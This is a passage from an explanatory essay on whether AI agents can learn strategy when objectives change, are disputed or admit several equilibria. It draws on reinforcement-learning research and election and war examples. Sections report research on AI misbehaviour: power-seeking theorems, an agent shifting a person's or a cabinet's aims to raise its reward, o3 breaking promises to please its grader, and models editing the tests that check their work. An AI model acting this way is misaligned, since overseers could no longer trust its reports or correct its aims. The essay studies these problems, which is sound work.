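Campaigns began using such systems before anyone knew whether the systems won votes. Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026) reported that companies were training bots to text in a candidate's style, talk with thousands of voters at once and record what each wanted. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes one such company, Convos, which messaged more than a million voters for a Democratic-aligned group in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones said they used AI daily. Some Republicans were polling simulated voters, an attempt to build the simulator that campaigns lack. This can help only if the simulated voters react as real ones do.

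These reports show that campaigns used AI in the 2026 midterms, but not how many votes it changed. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that the most important uses might not become known until 2027 or later. A campaign could measure a chatbot's effect by texting a random half of its list, then using surveys or precinct results to compare how the two halves voted.

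Suppose a million voters get a text, 2% of them have a long conversation with the bot, and each point on the rating scale is worth one vote per hundred of these people. An effect of 3.9 points would bring 780 votes on the day of the conversation, and an effect of 1.9 points months later would bring 380 votes. Either could decide a very close race, but few races are that close.

The evidence on election campaigns counts against the idea that a fixed win condition is enough for machines to master a contest. Machines are already better than experts at changing what someone says at the end of a chat, where feedback is quick and plentiful. Turning that into votes is harder because people are difficult to reach, they forget, and each election differs from the last. The evidence doesn't show that machines could manage without a win condition, which may be necessary even if it isn't enough.

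### What the count leaves open

Even an election's win condition depends on people to apply it. In 2000, Florida officials certified George W. Bush as the winner by 537 votes out of about six million, and the US Supreme Court stopped a recount. News organisations later had the disputed ballots examined and found that Bush would still have won the partial recounts Al Gore had asked for, but that Gore would have narrowly won a full statewide review of them. The rule was vague about what counted as a vote, and the margin was small enough that this could affect the result.

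Joe Biden clearly won the 2020 election, with 306 electoral votes to Donald Trump's 232, and Trump and his allies lost nearly all of their more than sixty lawsuits over it. Trump still refused to accept defeat, and his supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was meeting to count the electoral votes. The 2000 election was much closer, but the dispute ended when Al Gore conceded after the Supreme Court ruled against him.

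When several parties win seats, the count may not decide who governs. If three parties have 45, 30 and 25 seats in a parliament of 100, any two can form a majority, and the largest may end up in opposition. In Poland in 2023, the governing Law and Justice party came first with 194 of 460 seats, but its opponents had 248 between them and took office. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that politicians form coalitions just large enough to win, because each extra partner wants a share of the rewards. On that view, a party may gain more from being a convenient partner than from winning a few more seats.

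Parties also differ in what they want from an election. The political scientist Kaare Strøm distinguishes parties that seek votes, office or policy, and argues that real parties want all three and often have to trade one for another. Britain's Liberal Democrats faced this choice in 2010, when they won 57 seats and joined a coalition with the Conservatives. They got five cabinet posts and a tax cut for low earners that they had campaigned for. Their candidates had also pledged to vote against any rise in university tuition fees, but the coalition nearly tripled the maximum fee. In the 2015 election, the party won only eight seats.

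A program rewarded for seats, and able to foresee the 2015 election result, would have advised the Liberal Democrats to stay out of government, while one rewarded for ministries or tax cuts would probably have advised them to join. Before training either program, the party would have had to decide how much it valued seats, ministries and tax cuts, and it could not have determined that from the votes it won in 2010.

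## Can an agent learn strategy when its objective changes or is not yet known?

Governments at war often lack the constant aim that an election gives a campaign. The first premise of the objection to machine strategists is that an agent can't learn strategy without such an aim, because its objective has to be known and stay constant during training. Whether that is true depends on what a reward can express and how much an agent can learn before anyone gives it an objective.

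### What a reward can express

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If the hypothesis is correct, some reward function should represent even an awkward war aim.

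Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with any such reward. One example is always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

Another of their examples works like this. A patrol ship alternates between two ports, each with a northern and a southern channel. To confuse the enemy, it should use the northern channel at one port and the southern at the other, and it doesn't matter which way round. Write NS for the total reward from going north at the first port and south at the second, and so on. Then

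$$\text{NS} + \text{SN} = \text{NN} + \text{SS}$$

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If NS and SN are each worth 10, NN and SS also add up to 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards puts both acceptable patterns above both unacceptable ones.

The repair is simple. If the state includes the channel the ship used last, the designer can reward it for using the other one.

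Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They start from someone's preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and show that a Markov reward can express them if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to be indifferent between them.
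2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

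The first four are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. So a victory condition of the form *R*(*s*, *h*), whose value depends on how the war has gone, can be expressed as a reward. The agent needs a record of the relevant history, though the full record may be too long for any real machine to store.

Some changing aims are easier still. If an aim depends on which party governs, the designer can add the governing party to the state, and the objective then stays constant over a larger set of states. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly notes that the state can absorb weightings that depend on context.

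Vague aims are harder, because they violate completeness. A cabinet that has never decided whether twelve attacks a month counts as stability has no preference for a reward to represent. Hard limits can instead violate independence. Suppose a government wants as much territory as possible, but only accepts plans with expected losses of at most 100 soldiers. Plan A gains 4 districts and loses 100 soldiers, while plan B gains 10 and loses 150, so the government prefers A. If there is a 50% chance of a ceasefire before either plan begins, with no gains or losses, plan B gains 5 districts on average and loses 75 soldiers, which is within the limit. Plan A now gains only 2 districts on average, so the government switches to B. No single reward maximised on average can reproduce this switch.

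A legislature may have good reasons to set a limit on casualties, so such a government is not necessarily irrational. Engineers can also train an agent to maximise one reward while keeping other quantities within limits. Strictly speaking, this abandons the reward hypothesis, but the agent still learns from reward. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Markov rewards are popular more because algorithms can use them easily than because of how much they can express.

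### Learning before the objective arrives

An agent that knows how its aim depends on events can learn from one large reward function. If nobody yet knows what the next government will want, the agent has to learn something useful for several possible aims. Researchers have developed various methods for this.

In multi-objective training, the designer keeps the parts of the reward separate, such as ground gained, lives lost and money spent. The agent receives weights for these parts as an extra input, and the weights vary during training. It learns a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, that responds to the weights. A commander can later set new weights without retraining the agent.

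A goal-conditioned policy instead takes a desired state, such as "our ship is in the northern harbour", as its extra input and receives a reward for reaching it. If the ship ends up in the southern harbour, the training program can still use the attempt by relabelling it as a success at getting there.

In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores widely without any reward and records what its actions lead to. Once it is given a reward function, it uses those records to calculate a good policy.

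Successor features do part of the calculation in advance. The designer chooses a list of features φ that might matter. For each of several policies π, the agent learns the total of each feature it can expect from a state *s*, with later amounts discounted by γ:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\phi(s_t)\right]$$

If the reward turns out to be a weighted sum of the features, with weights *w*, the policy's value is *w* · ψ. Suppose a navy has learned two policies before an election. One government would give each escorted ship 1 point, each destroyed gun 2 and each lost sailor −1. Its rival would give them 1, 0 and −2.

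| Policy | Ships escorted | Guns destroyed | Sailors lost | Value to first government | Value to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort convoys | 40 | 2 | 5 | 39 | 30 |
| Raid the shore | 5 | 30 | 20 | 45 | −35 |

The navy can switch from raids to escorts on the day the second government takes office, without any new training.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is an attempt to extend this to almost any reward. One method, forward-backward representations, learns how often each of a large family of policies would visit different states. Once the reward is known, the program uses it to choose a policy from the family, which the agent can follow immediately.

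All these methods assume that training has somehow covered the range of possible objectives. Multi-objective training and successor features require the new objective to be a combination of things the designer listed. A goal-conditioned policy needs an objective that can be stated as reaching a particular state. Reward-free exploration and zero-shot learning need data that include the situations that turn out to matter. Someone also has to tell the agent what the new objective is, and the world has to respond to its actions much as it did in training.

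In the Korean War, for example, an agent that had prepared in 1950 for every possible weighting of territory and casualties would have had no advantage in the later dispute over whether prisoners had to return home. A zero-shot agent might have handled that dispute, but only if its description of the world included prisoners and its experience included negotiations about them.

Abel and colleagues also found that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having a single function that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which war the agent will fight may therefore be unable to write the reward function in advance, even if the task is clear.

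### New weights and new orders

Training on several objectives can help an agent even if its main objective never changes. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes a method in which the agent acts under one main reward and the program stores the parts of that reward separately. When the agent later learns from a stored experience, the program may recalculate the reward with different weights, and it gives the agent those weights. By default, about half the updates use the main reward. Adding this method to a strong existing one improved performance on the main objective by about 10% across 23 simulated control tasks.

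The agents also became easier to redirect. On three tasks with simulated bodies, the researchers asked trained agents to run at other speeds, stand at other heights or walk with other penalties for effort. The average score on these alternatives was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.58 with the new method. Performance fell as the requested objective moved further from the main one, as the coverage assumption predicts. In a separate comparison with a small budget of experience, successor features and forward-backward representations did much worse than the new method, though researchers usually train forward-backward representations on far more data.

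Running at a new speed is very different from fighting for a new aim. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) come closer to military command in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. Their agent plays MicroRTS, a small war game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. A program called the strategist issues orders during the game, and another called the executor moves the units. The strategist chooses one order from each of four groups, which cover the economy, the types of unit, the army's posture and the use of workers. The 16 orders allow 192 combinations. Training rewards the executor for playing well and gives more weight to any order whose target the executor meets less than 80% of the time.

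By the end of training, the executor met the targets for all 16 orders at least 75% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the orders caused this behavior. They replayed games up to the same point, changed one order and compared what happened next. Every new military unit was heavy with an order for heavy units, and none was without it. An order to expand the economy also worked. But an order to attack did not move the army forward, and an order to harass the enemy did not send workers forward, although the executor had met the targets for both orders about 79% of the time in training.

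The executor met these two targets partly by doing what it would have done anyway. In one set of test positions it met the attack target every time, but its army advanced just as far under orders to defend. Leenders and colleagues conclude that designers should measure obedience by comparing different orders in the same situation. Without that comparison, a commander could think an order caused behavior that would have happened anyway.

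Against the two strongest opponents it had not met in training, the system won 97% and 34% of its games, while a similar agent trained without orders won 55% and 1%. The executor did about as well with one well-chosen set of orders for each opponent, so changing orders mid-game does not explain the improvement. In the replayed games, ordering heavy instead of light units against one opponent turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. The orders changed only how the agent played, since winning the game was always the aim. The comparison also covers only one training run of each agent, on one map.

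### Gathering what helps under many aims

An agent may have to act before anyone gives it an objective. It could then gather things that are useful for many aims, such as fuel, allies or time. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across a range of reward functions *R*:

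$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V*\* is the best total reward the agent can expect from *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect, and puts the rest on a per-step scale. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state that it can never leave has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3.

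The main theorems compare choices by counting reward functions. Suppose going left leads to outcome X, while going right lets the agent choose between Y and Z. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and going right is best in four of them. Whenever X is the best outcome, swapping the values of X and Y gives a reward function under which going right is best. In general, if the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, at least as many of these assignments favour the first action as favour the second.

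In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would therefore avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

The theory's strict conditions require an environment with a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, and a larger set of options that contains an exact copy of the smaller one. Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the theory to learned policies. "Most" also gives every reassignment of values equal weight, although governments don't choose their aims at random. A government that mainly wants to persuade its neighbour that it is harmless, for example, has little use for a larger fleet.

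The theorem is also hard to apply to war because it treats that neighbour, like everyone else, as part of an environment that responds by fixed rules. A real rival may see a fleet built to keep options open as preparation for an attack, and strike first. Resources are a sensible stand-in for an unknown aim, but gathering them can start a contest that the eventual aim didn't require.

The Generals.io agent shows how resources can help when the final aim is known. Its extra rewards came from a score for each position,

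$$\Phi = 0.3\,\phi_{\text{land}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{army}} + 0.4\,\phi_{\text{castle}}$$

where each φ is the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's holdings and its opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Castles produce new troops every turn, so holding more of them pays off later. According to *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, agents without these rewards soon learned to gather an army and attack, which experienced players could fend off. Agents with them built up an advantage first, and beat the others in 71.9% of games. After further training against a pool of its earlier versions, the final agent reached the top 0.003% of human players in two-player games.

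However, its designers could choose land, troops and castles as guides only because they already knew what wins the game.

### When extra rewards distort play

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Unlike the extra rewards for the Generals.io agent, some kinds of shaping can change which strategy is best.

In *MiniHedgemony*, two Stanford students, Wang and Soatto, tested how agents learn strategy under different rewards in a 20-turn game loosely modelled on a RAND wargame. When they rewarded agents according to the game's own rules, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. To encourage more careful strategies, they then added an extra penalty for bad outcomes and a penalty for taking actions. The agents became passive, and many games ran out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to protect their scores and avoid a decisive fight.

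A penalty on each action can make doing nothing better than playing to win. Suppose a player who acts on every turn wins 60% of the time and loses the rest. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the player averages 0.2. If each action carries a penalty of 0.02 and a game takes twenty actions, the average falls to −0.2. If both sides can get 0 by doing nothing until time runs out, that is now the better choice.

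Wang and Soatto suspect that their game already rewarded caution, so the extra terms counted it twice. The experiment shows that a reward meant to encourage prudence can stop an agent from learning the game. It can't show how a skilled but cautious agent would behave, because the agents with added penalties never learned to play well.

The classic proof for the safe kind of shaping assumes that Φ never changes, but many newer systems revise their extra rewards as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods and finds that the relationship between the speed of revision and the stability of learning is still unresolved.

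### An objective the agent can influence

So far, the objective has come from outside the agent. The hardest case is when the agent's own actions can change the objective. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by adding a person's current outlook, θ, to the usual model. Each outlook has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, and each action can affect both the world and the outlook.

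Carroll and colleagues' main example is an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates later ones at +100. An agent that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, therefore has a positive total from the third round. They prove a more general version for cases with two outlooks and a one-way change between them. If the average reward the agent can get after the change is higher than the best it can get without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

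The designer has to choose whether the agent should serve Bob's old outlook or his new one before the agent can learn a best policy. Adding Bob's outlook to the state doesn't settle this, because it only identifies which outlook he has.

The same problem arises in war if the agent advises a cabinet. Suppose the enemy has closed a strait, and the navy has already destroyed the guns on the shore. The cabinet wants the strait open and gives the agent 10 points for each month in which its aim is met. Over a year, the agent can either spend two months clearing the strait, which then stays open for ten, or spend two months persuading the cabinet that the aim was really to destroy the guns. Leaders sometimes persuade themselves of this kind of thing.

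| Which aim counts | Clear the strait | Redefine success |
|---|---|---|
| The aim the cabinet holds each month | 100 | 100 |
| The aim it holds at the end of the year | 100 | 120 |
| The aim it held at the start | 100 | 0 |

If the cabinet judges each month by its aim at the time, redefining success scores the same as clearing the strait, provided that clearing it is certain to work. If clearing the strait has only an 80% chance of success, it averages 80 points, and redefining success scores higher. If the cabinet judges the whole year by its final aim, redefining success scores higher even when clearing the strait is certain to work, because the guns had been destroyed all along.

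Judging everything by the original aim removes the temptation in this example but causes problems in other cases. If voters elect a government that sincerely wants peace more than an open strait, the agent would keep pursuing the old aim and might try to change the new government's mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that serving someone's original wishes can lead an agent to change that person. Their example is a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

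Shortening the agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. It would stop an agent from influencing Bob for the sake of later rounds, but some kinds of influence benefit the agent immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more attention right away, even though it later makes readers trust the system less.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or can make the agent too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if every outlook the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In the strait example, this rule seems to allow clearing the strait, which helps under the original aim and does no harm under the redefined one. But the rule would forbid it if a cabinet that had adopted the redefined aim would count two more months of fighting as a loss.

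### Must the objective be constant?

The first premise is false as a claim about every possible method. The redirected agents of Nauman and colleagues followed objectives they received only after training, and a change that depends on observable events doesn't require a special method. The premise is still partly right about present methods. The agents in these experiments coped with new weights and some new orders, but only in small simulated worlds and within a range their designers had set. None of them had to pursue an aim that nobody had thought of beforehand, as the American negotiators in Korea did.

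The stronger claim still fails when the agent can influence its objective, because the agent could learn either plan for the strait from reward. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which version of the aim counts before the agent can change that person's mind.

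## Learning an objective from people who disagree

Usually several people have to decide which aim counts, and they disagree. The second premise of the objection to machine strategists is that an agent can't learn strategy unless people agree on a standard of success. Chatbot developers faced this problem early, because nobody can write down a rule for a good answer and users want different things. They usually use reward learning, which infers a reward function from people's choices, ratings or behaviour.

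### From comparisons to a score

Imagine a defence ministry that wants an agent to draft campaign plans. It shows officers two plans at a time and asks which is better. It then trains a neural network, the reward model, to give each plan *a* a score *u*(*a*), on the assumption that an officer prefers *a* to *b* with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the officers' answers as closely as possible. If 73% of the answers favour *a*, its score ends up about 1 point above *b*'s, and if 95% do, about 3 points above. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to write plans that score well.

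The formula treats inconsistent answers as mistakes and assumes that people make more of them when two plans are almost equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, these mistakes reveal how much better one course of events is than another. Comparisons without errors may reveal only which is better.

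### What a halted offensive reveals

The ministry could instead try to learn aims from what states do, as it would have to do for an enemy. Suppose an army halts outside a capital, where an attack would bring losses worth 10. Leaders who value the capital at 100 but see only a 5% chance of taking it expect to gain 5, so they would halt. Leaders who value it at 8 and see a 90% chance of taking it expect to gain 7.2, so they would halt too. If reinforcements then raise the chance to 95% in both cases, only the leaders who value the capital at 100 will attack.

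*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It models a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes an observer who can predict every action.

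Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One very simple explanation of the halted army is that its leaders want nothing and just act as they do. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. For example, leaders who skilfully try to take the capital behave exactly like leaders who want to avoid taking it but always choose the worst way to avoid it.

The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, since it depends on the computer language used to measure simplicity. People can still work out each other's aims by assuming that others are roughly competent and want ordinary things, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs such assumptions too. In wartime, people dispute these assumptions. Two analysts could read all of President Trump's statements on Iran and still disagree about whether his changing demands were confusion or bargaining.

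Even if an observer knows that a general is competent, more than one reward function can fit his behaviour. Suppose an attack is equally likely to win a bridge or lose a brigade, and the general's behaviour shows that he values the attack at 2 on average. He might value winning the bridge at 10 and losing the brigade at −6. Valuing the bridge at −6 and the lost brigade at 10 would be absurd, but it gives the same average and so predicts the same behaviour. If new guns raise the chance of winning the bridge to 90%, the attack is worth 8.4 under the first reward function and −4.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, behaviour in the old circumstances may put no limit on the reward in the new ones.

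Asking the general to choose between the bridge and the lost brigade would show which matters more to the general, so comparisons are worth collecting. But learning an objective from comparisons this way assumes that all the answers reflect the same aim.

### Whose aim wins

If 60% of officers prefer one plan to another, they may all be close to indifferent, or they may belong to two camps that feel strongly. The formula can't distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters differ in ways the reward model can't see, it ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, and an option ties with itself, the Borda count of *a* among *n* options is

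$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often. The numbers below come from one of their examples, with war plans as the options:

| | Take the capital | Keep the border province | Cease fire now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
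| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Taking the capital has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other plans. The reward model nevertheless scores keeping the province highest, because 30% of people rank it first and everyone else ranks it second. An agent trained on this score would try to keep the province.

The result also depends on which plans are on the list. Without the ceasefire, the first choice of only 10%, taking the capital would win 0.55 to 0.45. Raters can also change the result by lying. If the 60% falsely say they prefer a ceasefire to keeping the province, the province's count falls to 0.40 and taking the capital wins.

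The Borda count barely reflects how strongly people feel. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot that advises on college admissions learns to say less about a grant for poor students because most of its users are well off, even though the few who need the grant need it badly. Giving more weight to strong feelings would help those students but also give extremists more influence.

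An agent can learn from people who disagree, because training turns any set of answers into a score. But in doing so, the developers choose a voting rule for combining those answers, perhaps without realising it, and some raters would have good reason to object to the result.

### Keeping the disagreement in view

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a range of possible scores. They tested it on chatbot conversations in which half the labels marked the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one. The data didn't indicate which standard each label used. They then compared models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. The new model did so in 32% when using each answer's average score, but in 13% when using a score near the bottom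 of its range. It was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers.

The improvement came entirely from caution, which is also a voting rule. Among the war plans, that rule would choose the ceasefire, whose lowest value is 2, even though it has the lowest average. Three defensible rules can therefore produce three different winners from the same ratings.

Developers could at least choose the voting rule openly, by training a model to predict what share of people would prefer one option to another and applying the rule afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this works for several rules, including one that picks the option with the most head-to-head victories. It doesn't work for a simple count of first choices, because you can't tell from those shares how many people put each option first. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any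 rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards voters for lying about their preferences, unless it relies on chance or lets one person decide everything.

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2016, the agent is uncertain about what the person wants. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a cabinet valuing an advance at 10 or at −8, and not advancing is worth 0. Advancing without asking is worth 1 on average. Asking first is worth 5 on average, because the agent will advance only if the cabinet wants it to. It should therefore ask, unless asking reduces the value by more than 4.

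This works well for a cabinet that hasn't yet said what it wants, but much less well for one that is divided. If one minister values the advance at 10 and another at −8, the agent can learn both numbers exactly and still not know whether to advance.

### Rubrics and machine judges

Comparisons show which plan people prefer but not why. Many developers now write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have an AI model mark answers against it. This lets them use reinforcement learning in fields where no program can check the answer. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test that uses more than 48,000 criteria to judge 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 doctors helped write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using rubrics. It scored up to about 30% better on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single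 overall mark.

AI judges are cheap, but they aren't a neutral standard. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel some of their data, it agreed with the original human labels 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and paid raters had agreed with each other in earlier work.

A rubric makes a dispute easier to see. A minister who wants the country's mines back and a minister who wants the enemy's ruler gone would assign different numbers of points to "the ruler leaves office", and they would have to agree on a number before training began. With comparisons, the compromise between their aims depends on who happened to answer the questions. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and the agent may learn to satisfy the judge in ways the writers did not intend.

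### Learning what the judge likes

Reward models are proxy measures, so Goodhart's law applies to them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the damage by letting one large reward model play the part of the human raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its answers and then optimised a language model against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

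$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* measures how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Bigger reward models and more data delayed the fall.

A language model can exploit such errors without knowing that a judge exists. More capable models also think about who is grading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model looks the same as one that does what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

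They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that had no safety training, and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of made-up memos, articles and other documents, according to which OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often each one broke its promise:

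| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either number alone. The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. So did tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, although the trend was unclear on some tasks. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the late version behaved much like the early one.

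Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests meant to check their work. One shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's preferred coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

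This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that training run, but it comes from one run and mostly short coding tasks, and the model was not the finished o3. Differences between the two sets of documents might also make a model favour one party, though they can't easily explain why the gap grew. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because punishing a model for a broken promise may teach it only that this grader checks promises.

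The experiment is also relevant to disputed aims, because it gave the model two authorities that wanted different things. The late version of the model mostly did what it thought the grader wanted. An agent advising a divided cabinet might similarly learn which minister's office grades its plans, and write them to please that minister.

### Questions both sides can check

People who dispute an aim can often agree on facts. Two allies may never agree on whether getting the mines back counts as victory, but they would agree on whether the mines had changed hands. An agent could therefore train on questions such as whether the enemy's ruler will still hold office on 1 March. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects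 a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards honesty. The same rule applies to both allies throughout training.

By 2026, machines were about as good at such questions as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the two on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

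The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. Its questions include who will win an election in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, AI systems finished first and second, and AFP reported that no AI system had won before.

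The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about a separate test. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the same test, finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model may therefore be able to match the best people on this test without knowing anything the market doesn't.

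Good forecasts could still settle many political arguments. Two ministers who both want a strait open may disagree only about whether bombing or talks will open it, and a forecast they both trust would resolve that disagreement.

The two allies want different things, so more accurate forecasts won't resolve their disagreement. Suppose one plan has an 80% chance of recovering the mines and a 10% chance of removing the ruler, while another has a 40% chance of recovering the mines and a 50% chance of removing the ruler. The ally that wants the mines will choose the first plan, and the ally that wants the ruler gone will choose the second.

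Someone also has to choose the questions, and nobody in June 1950 would have thought to ask about prisoners in Korea. Forecasts about plans are harder to check than forecasts about elections, because if the allies adopt the first plan, they never find out whether the forecast for the second was right.

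## Games with several equilibria and no single best strategy

The third premise of the objection to machine strategists, that an objective determines a best strategy, is true in chess but often fails when players could gain by acting together. For example, two allies can know exactly what each of them wants but not which plan to follow, because the best plan for each depends on what the other does.

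### A guarantee against any opponent

Suppose a raider can enter a northern channel, where the ships are worth 3, or a southern one, where they are worth 1. A patrol can guard only one channel, and a raider who meets it gets nothing. The patrol's side loses whatever the raider gains. If the raider always goes north, the patrol will guard the north and the raider will gain nothing. But a raider who goes north one time in four, at random, gains 0.75 on average whichever channel the patrol guards. The patrol can hold the raider to that average by guarding the north three times in four, also at random.

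In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value *v* like this one. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average gain when the players use the possibly random strategies *x* and *y*, then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

Under the minimax theorem, the most the first player can guarantee equals the lowest gain to which the second player can hold the first. This shared value, *v*, gives "best play" a clear meaning, because an equilibrium strategy secures the first player at least *v* against any opponent. If there are several equilibria, the players can take their strategies from different ones and the result is still an equilibrium. Two programs can therefore train separately and play each other without either needing information about the other's training. The theorem depends on what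 Clausewitz called polarity, that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

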